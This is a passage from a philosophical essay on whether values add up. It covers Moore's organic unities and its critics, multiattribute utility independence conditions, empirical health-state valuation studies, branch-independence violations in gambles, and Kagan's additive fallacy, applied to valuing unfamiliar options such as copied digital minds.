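Fletcher (2010), in *Brown and Moore's Value Invariabilism vs Dancy's Variabilism*, replies that Moore's view is no simpler than Dancy's. Suppose a man takes pleasure in believing that a colleague admires him. On Moore's view, the pleasure might be worth 5 in every case, while the colleague's attitude is worth 5 if it is admiration, 0 if it is indifference and −5 if it is loathing. The three combinations might then be worth 20, 3 and −10, which differ from the sums of their parts by 10, −2 and −10. Moore therefore needs a different value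 for each whole, just as Dancy needs a different value for the pleasure in each context. Fletcher thinks Dancy's view may be better, because people seem to be judging the same pleasure differently rather than judging different things. Learning the values from judgments would take about the same number of judgments on either view.

### Whether there is a sum to compare with

Moore defines an organic unity by comparing the value of a whole with a sum. Erik Carlson objects that this presupposes a scale on which values can be added. Lengths have such a scale. Anyone who lays two rods end to end gets the sum of their lengths, and replacing one rod with a longer one always makes the total longer, whatever the length of the other rod. Values would have to meet a similar condition:

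a is better than b if and only if a with c is better than b with c

An example from Roderick Chisholm seems to show that values don't always add like numbers. Let *a* and *c* be the contemplation of two exactly similar beautiful paintings, and let *b* be the contemplation of a beautiful piece of music. Suppose *a* is slightly better than *b*. It still seems better to have the music and one painting than to have two paintings that look the same. But if the values were numbers that added, *a* > *b* would guarantee that *a* + *c* > *b* + *c*. If Chisholm's judgment is right, no additive scale can represent these values, so the sum that Moore's definition compares with the whole doesn't exist.

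Carlson suggests defining an organic unity as a whole that involves this kind of reversal. This definition requires only rankings, so people could show that two features interact without assigning numerical values. The voting example contains a similar reversal, since copying helps only a society without votes.

It can still be hard to tell whether a reversal is real. Heathwood reports that some critics explain away similar examples, which compare varied and monotonous lives, by pointing out that monotony causes boredom. A defender of addition could then count boredom as one more familiar feature. The same reply might apply to the two paintings, but it fails if the second painting is less valuable even to someone who isn't bored.

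A defender of the conditional reading might try to save the condition by claiming that the music becomes more valuable when it accompanies the painting. Carlson finds this arbitrary, because one could equally say that the painting's value changes. The move looks worse when applied to crime and punishment. Suppose Alf and Beth commit equally bad crimes and only Beth is punished. Her crime and her punishment together are less bad than Alf's crime and her punishment together. To keep the condition, one would have to say that punishing Beth makes her crime less bad than Alf's. It is more natural to say that her punishment is less bad when it accompanies her own crime, but then the condition fails.

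### Zimmerman's case against organic unities

Zimmerman (2015), in *On the Nature, Existence and Significance of Organic Unities*, agrees that pleasure in another's pain is bad but sees no need to call it an organic unity. In his example, John is pleased at Mary's pain. Suppose that this is worth −10 and that John's being pleased is worth +5. Moore then needs another −15 from the combination. Zimmerman thinks the mistake is the +5, and argues as follows:

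1. The things that have value for their own sake are states, such as a particular person's being pleased at a particular time.
2. A less specific state is part of the more specific state that makes it occur. John is pleased because he is pleased at Mary's pain, so his being pleased is part of his being pleased at her pain.
3. If a state is good for its own sake, it is fitting to favour it when contemplating it as such. If it is bad, it is fitting to disfavour it.
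4. When people contemplate only the fact that John is pleased, with no information about what pleases him, it is not fitting to favour it, disfavour it or be indifferent to it.
5. John's being pleased therefore has no value for its own sake, not even a value of zero. Zimmerman calls it "evaluatively inadequate".
6. John's being pleased at Mary's pain does have a value, −10, and none of its parts has one. There is nothing to add to the −10, so there is no gap between the whole and its valuable parts.

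Zimmerman also avoids double counting by adding up only states with basic value, meaning those that have value although none of their parts do. If John is sitting down and smoking a cigar, then "pleased at Mary's pain while sitting" and "pleased at Mary's pain while sitting and smoking a cigar" are also states worth −10. He leaves them out because each contains John's pleasure at Mary's pain, which already has value.

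The third premise replaces Moore's method of isolation. Zimmerman agrees with Noah Lemos that nothing can exist alone in the way Moore asks people to imagine. John's being pleased, for example, cannot exist without John. Lemos instead isolates the state in thought, by attending only to it under a particular description. Zimmerman argues that Moore's version leads people to evaluate the wrong thing. They imagine John "just pleased", with a pleasure that is neither appropriate nor inappropriate. That pleasure may well be good, but it is not part of John's inappropriate pleasure at Mary's pain.

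The fourth premise is the easiest to doubt. People who hear only that a stranger is pleased will often be glad. Lemos similarly objects that John's being pleased is surely preferable to Jane's being in pain, even when nobody knows what either feeling is about. Zimmerman replies that people prefer it for the sake of the more specific states behind it. The gladness about the stranger could have the same explanation, because most pleasures are innocent. If John's pleasure is malicious, it is hard to find anything in it to be glad about. Zimmerman's view can also accommodate Moore's observation that more delight makes cruelty worse, since the value of a pleasure at someone's pain can fall as the pleasure becomes more intense.

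Compassion is a harder case for Zimmerman. Many philosophers think it is good that Jane feels pain at Mary's suffering, yet Jane's pain also seems bad, so mixed feelings are fitting. Zimmerman grants both judgments for the sake of argument. He suggests that the whole has another part, Jane's experiencing an appropriate emotion, whose value outweighs the badness of the pain. He admits he has no argument that the values balance this way, but sees no good reason to deny it. W. D. Ross had objected to this kind of explanation much earlier, writing that the co-presence of elements in certain relations "cannot fairly be called another element".

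Like the extra feature about rigged elections in the voting example, this added part helps only if people know in advance what appropriate emotions are worth.

Zimmerman claims to have shown only that Moore had no right to call the existence of organic unities certain, not that there are none. He also doubts that much depends on the dispute, because both sides usually agree about the value of the wholes. But the dispute does matter to the argument for decomposition. Zimmerman preserves addition by making the units more specific, so people must judge pleasure in music and pleasure in cruelty separately instead of starting from the value of pleasure. The pleasure a digital mind takes in merging with its copy might be another such unit, and nobody has judged its value. The difficulty then lies in what each feature contributes (premise 2), not in how the contributions combine (premise 3).

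### Kinds of parts

Campbell Brown has since argued that the dispute over additivity matters only for some kinds of parts. For example, a painting's two halves can exist separately, and a painter who likes only one can cut the other off. If the painting is good because its halves contrast, and neither half contains any contrast, then the claim that the painting's value is the sum of its halves' values is both important and implausible.

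Facts about a person have parts in a different sense. As the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz explains Brown's idea, "Sue is virtuous" is part of "Sue is virtuous and happy" because it is part of what is required for the larger statement to be true. But Sue cannot be virtuous without being either happy or not happy. Brown calls such parts incomplete and thinks their values have no practical importance of their own.

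He also proves that when parts are of this kind, some additive assignment fits any values at all for the wholes. Take Kant's view, as Brown presents it, that happiness makes things better if a person is virtuous and worse if the person is vicious. Suppose the four possibilities have these values:

| | Happy | Unhappy |
|---|---|---|
| Virtuous | 6 | 4 |
| Vicious | 0 | 2 |

Virtue and happiness interact here, since happiness adds 2 if Sue is virtuous and subtracts 2 if she is vicious. Brown's proof divides each possibility into "either-or" statements and gives each statement a value. Here "virtuous or happy" is worth 2, "virtuous or unhappy" 4, "vicious or happy" 0 and "vicious or unhappy" −2. If Sue is virtuous and happy, the first three statements are true, and their values add up to the correct total of 6. The sums are also correct for the other three possibilities.

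We can find the value of −2 for "vicious or unhappy" only by working backwards from the values in the table. Brown accepts this because he asks only whether values can add, not whether the parts explain the whole. The decomposition claim requires more, because we must be able to predict the value of a new option from its parts, and we can't do that with a formula that can be constructed only after seeing all the values.

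Graham Oddie proposed a stricter test, which a view passes if its values add when the possibilities are described using some set of independent features. Kant's view passes if "gets what she deserves" replaces "happy". Virtue is then worth 4 and getting what one deserves is worth 2, which gives 6, 4, 2 and 0 as required. People have views about desert from many other situations, so this description could help them with a new case.

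Choosing better features doesn't always remove an interaction. Suppose that virtue combined with happiness has one value and the other three combinations all share a lower one. No pair of independent yes-or-no features will make those values add. Brown thinks Oddie's test is arbitrary, partly because it can never be met when the number of possibilities is prime. But Oddie's test is more useful than Brown's for predicting verdicts, because a feature such as desert can be learned in one case and applied in another.

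### Learning how familiar things combine

Moore can appeal to his readers' judgment about cruelty, punishment and beauty because they already know how combining these parts affects the value of the whole. His examples are therefore good evidence that such interactions exist, but they give no reason to think people cannot learn them.

Some of the interactions follow the sign rule of multiplication, in which two negatives make a positive. In *The Ideal*, Moore treats the love of good or beautiful things as good, and the love of evil things, such as the enjoyment of pain in cruelty, as bad. Hatred of what is good is also bad, and he thinks this is part of what is wrong with envy. Hatred of what is evil can be good, as in courage and compassion, although the evil itself may still leave the total situation bad.

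People could apply this pattern to a society of digital minds. If it is bad to delete a mind that wants to go on living, then it is also bad to enjoy the deletion, although nobody has ever had to judge that enjoyment. The pattern doesn't indicate how bad the enjoyment is, and people need to know the value of the thing enjoyed before they can apply it. For example, a rule about attitudes can't settle whether two copies should look forward to merging, because that depends on whether merging is more like a reunion or a death.

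Moore holds that a judgment of intrinsic value, if true of one instance of a thing, is true of every instance. A correct judgment of a whole therefore applies wherever exactly that kind of whole recurs. A new kind of whole needs its own judgment, and Moore writes in *The Ideal* that people cannot compare the values of things unless they have those things before their minds. He also infers from organic unities that the best possible whole might contain none of the goods people know, since leaving out something good can sometimes make a whole better. Moore thought nobody could be entitled to assert that the best whole contains none of these goods, or to rule it out.

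## Independence conditions on preferences, and how people violate them

Moore judged wholes one at a time, whereas decision theorists ask what conditions a person's preferences must meet for a simple rule to describe all of them, and then test whether real preferences meet those conditions. Each independence condition requires that preferences over some of an option's features, called attributes, stay the same when something about the other attributes changes.

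### Preferential, utility and additive independence

The weakest condition concerns options that people would get for certain. Attributes are preferentially independent of the rest if a person's preferences over them do not depend on the levels at which the rest are fixed. For example, if salary and commute are preferentially independent of weather, someone who prefers a high salary with a long commute to a low salary with a short one in a rainy city will also prefer it in a sunny one. Chisholm's example of two identical paintings seems to violate a condition of this kind, since which first artwork is better depends on the second.

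Suppose the condition holds for every subset of the attributes, and at least three attributes matter to the person. Then, given some technical assumptions such as continuity, an additive function ranks all the options as the person does. With only two attributes, the condition requires little more than that the person's ranking of the levels of one attribute doesn't depend on the level of the other. Many non-additive rules satisfy that, so the theorem for two attributes needs a further assumption.

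The additive function in this theorem is ordinal, so it gives only the order of the options. Adding and multiplying gave different scores in the earlier table of harms, but both rules satisfy preferential independence, because logarithms turn products into sums. *Multiattribute Utility Functions Satisfying Mutual Preferential Independence* (2015) shows that if preferences meet this condition and utility rises with each attribute while the others are at their best, utility must combine single-attribute utilities through one "generating function". The ranking of outcomes that are certain doesn't determine that function.

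Choices between gambles reveal more about preferences than choices between certain outcomes. Decision theorists define utility so that a person prefers the gamble with the higher average utility. An attribute is utility independent of the other attributes if preferences between gambles on it do not depend on their levels. For example, if years of life are utility independent of health, someone who prefers ten more years for certain to an even chance of five or twenty has the same preference with or without a bad knee. Keeney (1971) introduced this condition in *Utility Independence and Preferences for Multiattributed Consequences* and showed that it permits a wider family of utility functions, of which the additive function is a special case.

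Three years later, in *Multiplicative Utility Functions* (1974), he gave conditions under which utility must be either multiplicative or additive. There are only as many conditions as attributes. Each involves trade-offs between two attributes or gambles over one, so people can check it by answering fairly simple questions. Keeney sketched a six-attribute application to the development of Mexico City's airport facilities.

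Additive independence is stronger. It holds if preferences between gambles depend only on how likely each level of each attribute is, and not on which levels occur together. For example, a person is indifferent between a coin toss for health and wealth or neither, and a coin toss for health alone or wealth alone. Each toss gives an even chance of health and an even chance of wealth. Fishburn (1965), in *Independence in Utility Theory with Whole Product Sets*, defined independence by indifference between special pairs of gambles like these, and proved that it makes utility a sum of functions of the single attributes. The proof for two attributes is short. If 0 stands for a baseline level of each, indifference means that

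½u(x, y) + ½u(0, 0) = ½u(x, 0) + ½u(0, y)

and setting u(0, 0) to zero gives u(x, y) = u(x, 0) + u(0, y).

This equation gave the earlier value of 7 for the society with both copying and votes. If that society is really worth −5, a coin toss between both features and neither is worth −2.5, while a coin toss between copying alone and votes alone is worth 3.5, so a person with these values is far from indifferent between the two tosses.

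Someone might also prefer the coin toss between health alone and wealth alone because it guarantees something good. Decision theorists call this preference multivariate risk aversion.

All three conditions apply to every level of every attribute, including levels nobody has encountered. Fishburn's theorem allows any attribute, including the number of times a mind has been copied. But it covers every combination of levels in the product set, and a survey can test only a few of them. Consistent answers about salaries, commutes and bad knees provide no evidence about whether the conditions hold for pleasures more intense than any human has felt, or for a life that fits a thousand subjective years into one. An argument for decomposition that assumes independence at those levels assumes much of what it needs to establish.

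### The multiplicative form

The multiplicative utility function is

1 + K·u = (1 + K·k₁·u₁)(1 + K·k₂·u₂) … (1 + K·kₙ·uₙ)

where *uᵢ* is the utility of attribute *i* on its own scale, from 0 at its worst level to 1 at its best. The weight *kᵢ* is the utility of an option with attribute *i* at its best and everything else at its worst. The constant *K* ensures that the option with everything at its best has a utility of 1.

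Suppose there are two attributes, with weights of 0.3 and 0.4. With both at their best, the formula becomes

1 + K = (1 + 0.3K)(1 + 0.4K) = 1 + 0.7K + 0.12K²

which gives K = 2.5. Multiplying out the general formula then gives

u = 0.3u₁ + 0.4u₂ + 0.3u₁u₂

The two attributes separately contribute 0.7, and the interaction term, K·k₁·k₂ = 2.5 × 0.3 × 0.4, adds the remaining 0.3. If the weights added up to 1, *K* would be zero and the function would be additive. If they added up to more than 1, *K* would be negative and the interaction term would lower the total.

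With twenty yes-or-no attributes, this formula needs twenty weights, whereas the full expansion has more than a million terms. The formula's information about interactions comes from how people set the weights. To find *k₁*, an interviewer looks for the probability at which a person is indifferent between two options. One is the first attribute at its best with everything else at its worst. The other is a gamble that yields everything at its best with that probability, and everything at its worst otherwise. The person therefore has to judge the combination of everything at its best before giving any weight. If nobody has encountered that combination, every weight depends on a guess about it.

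### Utilities with no floor or ceiling

Fishburn and Keeney (1975), in *Generalized Utility Independence and Some Implications*, loosened the condition so that preferences over one attribute may also reverse as the others change. The voting example fits this looser condition. With *x* for copying and *y* for votes, each 0 or 1, its values follow a multiplicative rule:

V = 1 − (1 − 3x)(1 − 4y)

When members get votes, the second bracket changes from 1 to −3, and copying changes from a benefit to a harm.

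Fishburn and Keeney derived additive, multiplicative and more general "quasi-additive" forms of utility from independence conditions on preferences. They proved that if utility is unbounded above and below, either the additive form holds or preferences over some attributes reverse.

The example with weights of 0.3 and 0.4 shows why. As long as both brackets in its formula are positive, their product, 1 + 2.5u, is also positive, so utility can't fall below −0.4. Now suppose the first attribute is comfort and the second is friendship, and someone faces a torment far worse than the old worst level of comfort, with *u₁* at −2. The first bracket becomes −0.5. Raising friendship from its worst level to its best then lowers utility from −0.6 to −0.8, so having good friends makes the torment worse. When *K* is negative, the same problem arises at the top of the scale, because utility has a ceiling.

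This matters for the extremes that a superintelligence might make possible. Some people believe that suffering can get worse, and happiness better, without limit. If their preferences take one of the three forms, they must either use the additive form everywhere or accept that some improvements eventually become harms. They can avoid this choice by rejecting the independence conditions at extreme levels or by deciding that utility is bounded after all. Judgments about ordinary lives can't settle which of these options is right. The rule with K = 2.5 might fit all those judgments perfectly and still imply that no outcome can have a utility below −0.4 unless preferences reverse.

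### Calculating the value of health

Health economists rely unusually heavily on these conditions because they need a common scale for treatments with very different effects. They value full health at 1, being dead at 0, and states that people consider worse than death below 0. Interviewers describe a health state to members of the public and ask them to make choices about it. In a time trade-off, someone who considers seven years in full health as good as ten years in the state gives the state a value of 0.7.

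The Health Utilities Index Mark 3 describes health using eight attributes, including vision and pain, each with five or six levels. This gives 972,000 possible health states, too many for anyone to rate, so researchers ask people about a small number and calculate values for the rest. This resembles the argument for decomposition, except that researchers can check the calculated values by asking people about those states.

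The Health Utilities Index Mark 3 uses the multiplicative formula, which is usually fitted to losses instead of gains. *Development of the Incontinence Utility Index*, which uses the same formula for another questionnaire, explains that people find it easier to imagine one attribute at its worst with the rest at their best. *Multiattribute and single-attribute utility functions for the health utilities index mark 3* (2002) presented the original function, which came from a survey in Hamilton, Ontario. The function's results had an agreement of 0.88 with separate, direct ratings of 73 states, where 1 is perfect.

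Noto, Shiroiwa and colleagues (2020), in *Development of a multiplicative, multi-attribute utility function*, repeated the exercise in Japan. They fitted the function to interviews with 774 people and checked it against the answers of 263 others about 53 health states. Agreement was 0.74. In their function, a person whose only problem is the worst level of vision has a value of 0.42, and one whose only problem is the worst level of hearing has 0.54. Adding the two losses would put a person with both problems at −0.04, slightly worse than dead, whereas the multiplicative formula gives 0.22.

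These numbers also imply the opposite of multivariate risk aversion. An even chance of having both problems or neither is worth 0.61, compared with 0.48 for an even chance of having one problem or the other.

The multiplicative formula uses the same constant for every interaction, so pain can't interact with mobility in one way and with anxiety in another. Nicolet, Groothuis-Oudshoorn and Krabbe (2018), in *Does Inclusion of Interactions Result in Higher Precision*, estimated the interactions separately for the EQ-5D, a questionnaire about mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. Its three-level version describes 243 health states. They selected 400 pairs of states in which neither was better on every dimension, and asked members of the Dutch public to choose the better state in each of 16 pairs. They analysed answers from 3,669 people.

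All ten pairs of dimensions interacted, with the strongest interaction between mobility and self-care. On a scale from 0 for the worst state to 1 for the best, including the interactions lowered values by 0.076 on average and by 0.129 at most. But it hardly improved the prediction of individual choices, raising pseudo-R², a measure of fit, from 0.174 to 0.177.

Nicolet and colleagues conclude that several health problems together are worse than the sum of their separate effects, but their coefficients imply the reverse for somebody who starts in full health. On the model's own scale, going from no problems to severe problems lowers the value of a health state by 1.96 for mobility and 1.47 for self-care. Severe problems with both lower it by 3.06, less than the sum of about 3.4. The first problems lower the value most, so moderately ill people are further below full health than addition predicts.

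On this reading, the Dutch results agree with later work. *Interaction Effects in Health State Valuation Studies* found in all three of its applications that each additional health problem lowers the value of a health state by less, and that ignoring interactions biases the values. *EQ-5D-5L Valuation Studies* found at least one significant interaction in each of 15 countries, and most of these interactions made the joint loss smaller. Including interactions reduced the squared prediction error in 13 of those countries, and the average reduction was 24.6%.

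### From single illnesses to several

Many patients have more than one illness, and researchers often know the average value of each illness but not of the combination, so they need a rule to estimate it. Suppose one condition has a value of 0.8 and another 0.7, where perfect health is 1. If losses add, having both is worth 0.5. If values multiply, it is worth 0.56. A third rule gives the combination the lower of the two values, 0.7. With more serious conditions, worth 0.4 and 0.3, the same rules give −0.3, 0.12 and 0.3.

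Multiplication has some theoretical appeal. *Deriving utility scores for co-morbid conditions* points out that the product of two values between 0 and 1 stays between 0 and 1, and that each new illness takes a share of a person's remaining health. But the rule fails for states worse than death, which have negative values. Multiplying −0.2 by −0.3 gives 0.06, so having both conditions would count as better than being dead.

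Ara and Wailoo (2010), in *Estimating health state utility values for comorbid health conditions*, reviewed eleven studies that tested these rules and some variants. No rule was consistently accurate across the full range of values. The lower-value rule did well in some studies of fairly healthy people, but in a study that included much worse health, its errors grew as health declined. Adding losses underestimated almost every value in one set of analyses. A formula that combines the rules using weights estimated from data looked most accurate, but it was unclear whether those weights would work elsewhere.

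Ara and Wailoo also show that the measured contribution of a health condition depends on the baseline. British survey respondents with a history of heart attack or angina had an average value of 0.632, where perfect health is 1. Their loss is 0.368 compared with perfect health, but only 0.181 compared with people of the same age who had no such history, because people of about 70 usually have other health problems too. Adding the losses from those other problems to the larger figure would count them twice. Premise 2 of the argument for decomposition, that judgments fix what each feature contributes, therefore needs a specified baseline, and it is not obvious what that would be for a new kind of mind.

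Health economists also combine values over time. To calculate quality-adjusted life years, they multiply the value of each period by its length and add the results, which assumes that the order of good and bad periods doesn't matter. *Testing the Additive Independence Assumption in the QALY Model* asked people about health that deteriorated, improved, or improved temporarily. One of the two cases in the main test showed a statistically significant departure from additivity. In another test, about as many people strictly preferred one profile as strictly preferred the other, and the two groups gave contrasting reasons. The study could not conclusively reject additive independence, but additive independence requires each person to be indifferent between profiles like these, and the people in these two groups were not. Their opposing preferences may cancel out in the average, so that an additive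 rule fits the group as a whole but is wrong about most of the people in it.

### Adding a new dimension

In all of these studies, researchers decided in advance which dimensions of health to describe. A few have also added a dimension to an existing questionnaire to test whether the values of the original dimensions stay the same. This is the closest measured analogue of a new feature entering an option. If values are additive, the new dimension should contribute its own value without changing the contributions of the others.

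Brazier, Rowen and colleagues (2011), in *The impact of adding an extra dimension to a preference-based measure*, tried this with a questionnaire about asthma. It covered patients' concern about their asthma, breathlessness, the effects of weather and pollution, sleep, and limits on activities. One group of British respondents valued states described in these terms, and another valued states with a line about pain or discomfort added. The groups had about 90 people each and gave 1,455 time trade-off values in total.

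Extreme pain had a large effect of its own, lowering the value of a state by 0.301. It also changed the effects of other problems:

| Worst level of each problem | Loss without the pain line | Loss with the pain line |
|---|---|---|
| Concern about asthma | 0.041 | 0.047 |
| Breathlessness | 0.167 | 0.047 |
| Weather and pollution | 0.057 | 0.033 |
| Sleep | 0.106 | 0.091 |
| Limited activities | 0.307 | 0.150 |
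| Pain or discomfort | – | 0.301 |
| Total | 0.678 | 0.669 |

The changes for breathlessness and activities were statistically significant. The totals were almost the same, so the weight on pain seems to have come from the problems already on the list. The worst state had a similar value in both groups, 0.26 without the pain line and 0.30 with it, even though the second description included extreme pain.

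Adding a line that said the person had no pain raised the value of one state from 0.64 to 0.78. The researchers then applied both sets of weights to 2,791 real asthma patients. If the effects of the dimensions were additive, including pain could only lower a patient's score or leave it unchanged. Instead, the average score rose from 0.733 to 0.833. It rose even among patients with moderate pain, from 0.677 to 0.787, and fell only among the 6% with extreme pain.

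Brazier and colleagues offer several explanations. Respondents who read nothing about pain may have assumed that there was some. They may have exaggerated whatever problems the card described, so that adding a line about pain made the asthma seem less serious. Or they may have counted the lines that said "no problem", so that each extra one made the state look better.

These explanations have different consequences for decomposition. If respondents imagined unmentioned pain, the contributions might still add once the description is complete, and the problem is with premise 1. The researchers doubt that imagined pain is a sufficient explanation, because respondents would have had to imagine substantial pain for the mention of moderate pain to raise the scores. If respondents exaggerated what was on the card or counted its lines, their judgments are poor evidence of how much breathlessness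 matters in either version. Premise 2 would then fail for an ordinary symptom that everyone has experienced.

A study with three other additions found a more regular pattern. Yang, Rowen and colleagues (2015), in *An Exploratory Study to Test the Impact on Three "Bolt-On" Items*, interviewed 300 people in South Yorkshire, in four groups of 75. One group valued ordinary EQ-5D states, and each of the others valued states that also described vision, hearing or tiredness. The researchers added each new problem to a mild, a moderate and a severe state:

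| Original state | Nothing added | Severe hearing problems | Severe vision problems | Severe tiredness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| Moderate | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.72 |
| Severe | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.34 |

Severe vision problems lowered the value of the mild state by 0.25, the moderate state by 0.12 and the severe state by 0.09, though the last drop was not statistically significant. No fixed deduction can describe all three, and Yang and colleagues conclude that an additive model is probably inadequate. As in the asthma study, favorable information could also change the value. The moderate state rose from 0.71 to 0.80 when the description said the person had no hearing problems.

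Multiplication describes some of these results better. The fairest comparison is between two descriptions that both mention the new dimension, one with severe problems and the other with none. On that comparison, severe hearing problems remove between 10% and 13% of the value of each state, and severe vision problems remove between 20% and 27%. Someone who knew how bad poor hearing is for a healthy person, and that such losses are proportional, could have predicted its effect on a very ill person fairly well. Tiredness is less regular, removing between 9% and 24%.

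This partly supports premise 3, because the rule used by the Health Utilities Index works tolerably for two problems that nobody had included in the EQ-5D before. The asthma results are less encouraging. Pain halved the effect of limited activities, cut the effect of breathlessness by more than two thirds and barely changed the effect of poor sleep. Brazier and colleagues argue that no constant multiplicative term could capture such uneven changes. Their study was too small to estimate a more complicated rule, and it compared two different groups of people, but the changes in the largest weights were much larger than chance would explain.

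Researchers do not rely on old weights when they extend these questionnaires for use in economic evaluation. The review *Measurement properties of the EQ-5D in populations with a mean age* notes that new valuation studies would be needed to include added dimensions in the calculated values. Proposed additions now go beyond bodily symptoms. *Comparative performance of EQ-5D-5L bolt-ons in China and the Netherlands* examines eight, including self-confidence and social relationships, and describes the official collection of such additions as experimental. Broader descriptions may also need more complicated rules, according to a contribution on "whole-person health" in *Abstracts Presented at the 32nd Annual Conference* of the International Society for Quality of Life Research.

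All of these additions were familiar. Respondents knew what pain, deafness and exhaustion are like, or at least knew people who had experienced them, and they could answer questions about the combinations. A panel asked about a mind that merges with its copies would have less relevant experience to draw on. It might also give less weight to its existing views about loneliness or death once the description mentioned merging, just as respondents gave less weight to breathlessness when the description mentioned pain.

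### Changing a prize that two gambles share

Choices about money show a similar effect in a simpler setting. Birnbaum and McIntosh (1996), in *Violations of Branch Independence in Choices between Gambles*, asked students to imagine drawing one of three slips of paper, each with a prize written on it. Most preferred a gamble with prizes of $2, $40 and $44 to one with $2, $10 and $98. Both gambles contain the $2 slip, so it gives no reason to choose one over the other. But when the researchers replaced the $2 with $136 in both gambles, most students preferred the one with $10 and $98.

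In the first experiment, with 106 students, the proportion choosing the $40 and $44 pair fell from 65% to 49%. In the second, with 48 students, it fell from 75% to 33%. The probabilities never change, so the condition these choices violate is preferential independence, with the three slips as the attributes.

A fairly simple rule accounts for the reversal. Suppose people give half of the weight to a gamble's lowest prize, a third to the middle one and a sixth to the highest. With the $2 slip, the $40 and $44 gamble is worth $21.67 and the other $20.67. With the $136 slip, the first is worth $57.33 and the second $60.33. Raising the shared prize from $2 to $136 changes the ranks of the other prizes, and therefore their weights. The rule implies no reversal when the shared prize changes but keeps its rank, and Birnbaum and McIntosh found no significant pattern of reversals in those cases. However,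 the shared prize changed by less in those cases, so the test was weaker.

People can violate independence in a regular way that an observer could learn and reuse, but the weights they give to outcomes aren't fixed. In *Violations of Branch Independence in Judgments of the Value of Gambles*, Birnbaum and Beeghley (1997) had people price 168 gambles both as buyers and as sellers. The participants violated branch independence in both roles, and the violations changed systematically with the role.

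This evidence is more about how people judge combinations than about what combinations are worth. Only one slip is drawn, so the prizes on different slips never occur together, whereas a life can contain both pain and friendship. Many decision theorists consider it irrational to let a prize that both options share affect the choice, and some of the students might have changed their answers if someone had pointed it out. It is harder to argue that a patient's deafness should not affect how much blindness matters.

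### Random errors and good predictions

A defender of independence can reply that some violations are just mistakes. People misread questions, lose concentration and give different answers on different days. In two of the studies that Ara and Wailoo reviewed, between 28% and 40% of valuations implied that having two health problems was better than having only one of them, which few people would defend on reflection.

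This reply can be tested, because random mistakes should go in both directions about equally often. In Birnbaum and McIntosh's second experiment, 22 of the 48 students reversed their preference between the two gambles described above, 21 of them in the same direction. If the reversals were random, a split this uneven would occur about once in 100,000 experiments. However, an earlier experiment by other researchers found little evidence of violations when every pair of gambles shared a prize. Seeing shared prizes repeatedly may have encouraged people to ignore them, whereas Birnbaum and McIntosh mixed such pairs with a larger number that shared nothing.

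Consistent patterns may also come from how a question is written. *Allais Paradoxes Can be Reversed by Presenting Choices in Canonical Split Form* (Birnbaum and Schmidt, 2010) examined a famous set of choices that violate expected utility theory. It tested whether the violations arise because people treat two separate chances of a prize differently from one chance of the same total size. According to its title, dividing up the gambles in a particular way can reverse the paradoxes. As with the added line about pain, the judgment depends on how many items the description lists.

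The other reply is that additive rules predict well enough despite the violations. Keeney's 1971 paper discussed using such simplified functions as approximations when their assumptions fail. In the Dutch EQ-5D study, 40 extra interaction terms reduced the average prediction error only from 0.058 to 0.053. Stronger support seems to come from *Examining the relationship between health-related quality of life and increasing numbers*, in which Barra, Augestad and colleagues (2015) analysed survey data from 39,817 Americans. They found that an additive rule, which subtracts a fixed amount for each diagnosis, explained more than 99% of the variation in average health values, and they recommend it unless there is compelling evidence for something more complicated.

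That figure describes nine group averages, for people with between zero and eight diagnoses, so it is weak evidence of how particular illnesses combine. Barra and colleagues also found that a multiplicative rule fits equally well. In their basic analysis of EQ-5D values, the additive rule starts at 0.946 and subtracts 0.026 for each diagnosis, while the multiplicative rule starts at 0.949 and reduces the value by 3% for each diagnosis. For eight diagnoses, both predict a value of about 0.74. For forty, the additive rule predicts −0.10, which is worse than death, and the multiplicative rule predicts 0.28.

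## Whether moral considerations add up

Health economists need hundreds of respondents to estimate how much pain or deafness matters, but moral philosophers often try to weigh a consideration with two imaginary cases that differ in only one factor. They ask whether the act in one case is worse than the act in the other, and infer how much that factor matters in every case. Shelly Kagan calls this the contrast strategy. If it works, philosophers can use a single pair of familiar cases to learn what a feature contributes to any option, including one that nobody has judged. Premise 2 of the argument for decomposition would then be easy to satisfy.

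The best-known example is from James Rachels, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bathtub. Jones plans to drown his own cousin but finds the boy already unconscious under water, and leaves him there. Smith kills and Jones lets die, yet Smith's behaviour seems no worse than Jones's. Rachels concluded that killing is in itself no worse than letting die, and that other factors must explain why typical killings are worse. He applied this to euthanasia, where many people object to killing a patient but accept letting one die.

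### The additive fallacy

Kagan (1988), in *The additive fallacy*, rejected this way of arguing. Rachels's reasoning has three premises:

1. Smith's act and Jones's act differ only in that one is a killing and the other a letting die.
2. The two acts are equally wrong.
3. If a factor matters morally, any two cases that differ only in that factor differ in moral status.

It follows that the difference between killing and letting die does not matter morally.

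Kagan challenges the third premise. It would be true if an act's moral status were the sum of contributions from each factor, because changing one factor would then change the total by the same amount in every case. He calls this the additive assumption and asks why factors should add rather than, say, multiply. He also points out that someone else could describe a pair of cases in which killing seems far worse than letting die. The same method would then prove both that killing is worse than letting die and that it is not.

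Self-defence is Kagan's example of a setting in which the difference seems to vanish. Suppose an attacker corners a woman beside a deep pit. In one version she saves herself by pushing him in. In another he slips, and she withholds a rope because he would resume the attack. Both acts seem permissible, and the push seems no worse. If the man were an innocent passer-by, pushing him would be much worse than failing to throw a rope. With invented scores:

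| | She lets him die | She kills him |
|---|---|---|
| Innocent man | −50 | −100 |
| Attacker | 0 | 0 |

If the considerations added up, killing the attacker would score −50, since killing scores 50 lower than letting die in the first row. All four scores fit a rule on which self-defence multiplies the badness of the act by zero.

A defender of addition can reply that two acts can both be permissible even if their totals differ. Perhaps self-defence contributes +120, so that letting the attacker die scores 70 and killing him scores 20, which preserves the difference of 50. But suppose the attacker's fall would also destroy a stranger's property, which contributes −30. The totals become 40 and −10, so the woman may withhold the rope but may not push. Anyone who thinks she may still do either has a reason to doubt these numbers, and the reply becomes less plausible with each further harm that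 leaves both acts with the same verdict.

### Additivity without atomism, and atomism without additivity

The additive assumption contains two separate claims. Additivity is the claim that an act's status is the sum of its factors' contributions. Atomism is the claim that a factor's contribution does not depend on which other factors are present.

Someone could keep additivity and give up atomism. Killing could, for example, contribute 50 more badness than letting die when the victim is innocent and no more when he is an attacker, and the contributions in each case would still add up. Someone could also keep atomism and give up additivity. Killing could always contribute −100, letting die −50, innocence 1 and self-defence 0, with a rule that multiplies the numbers that apply in each case.

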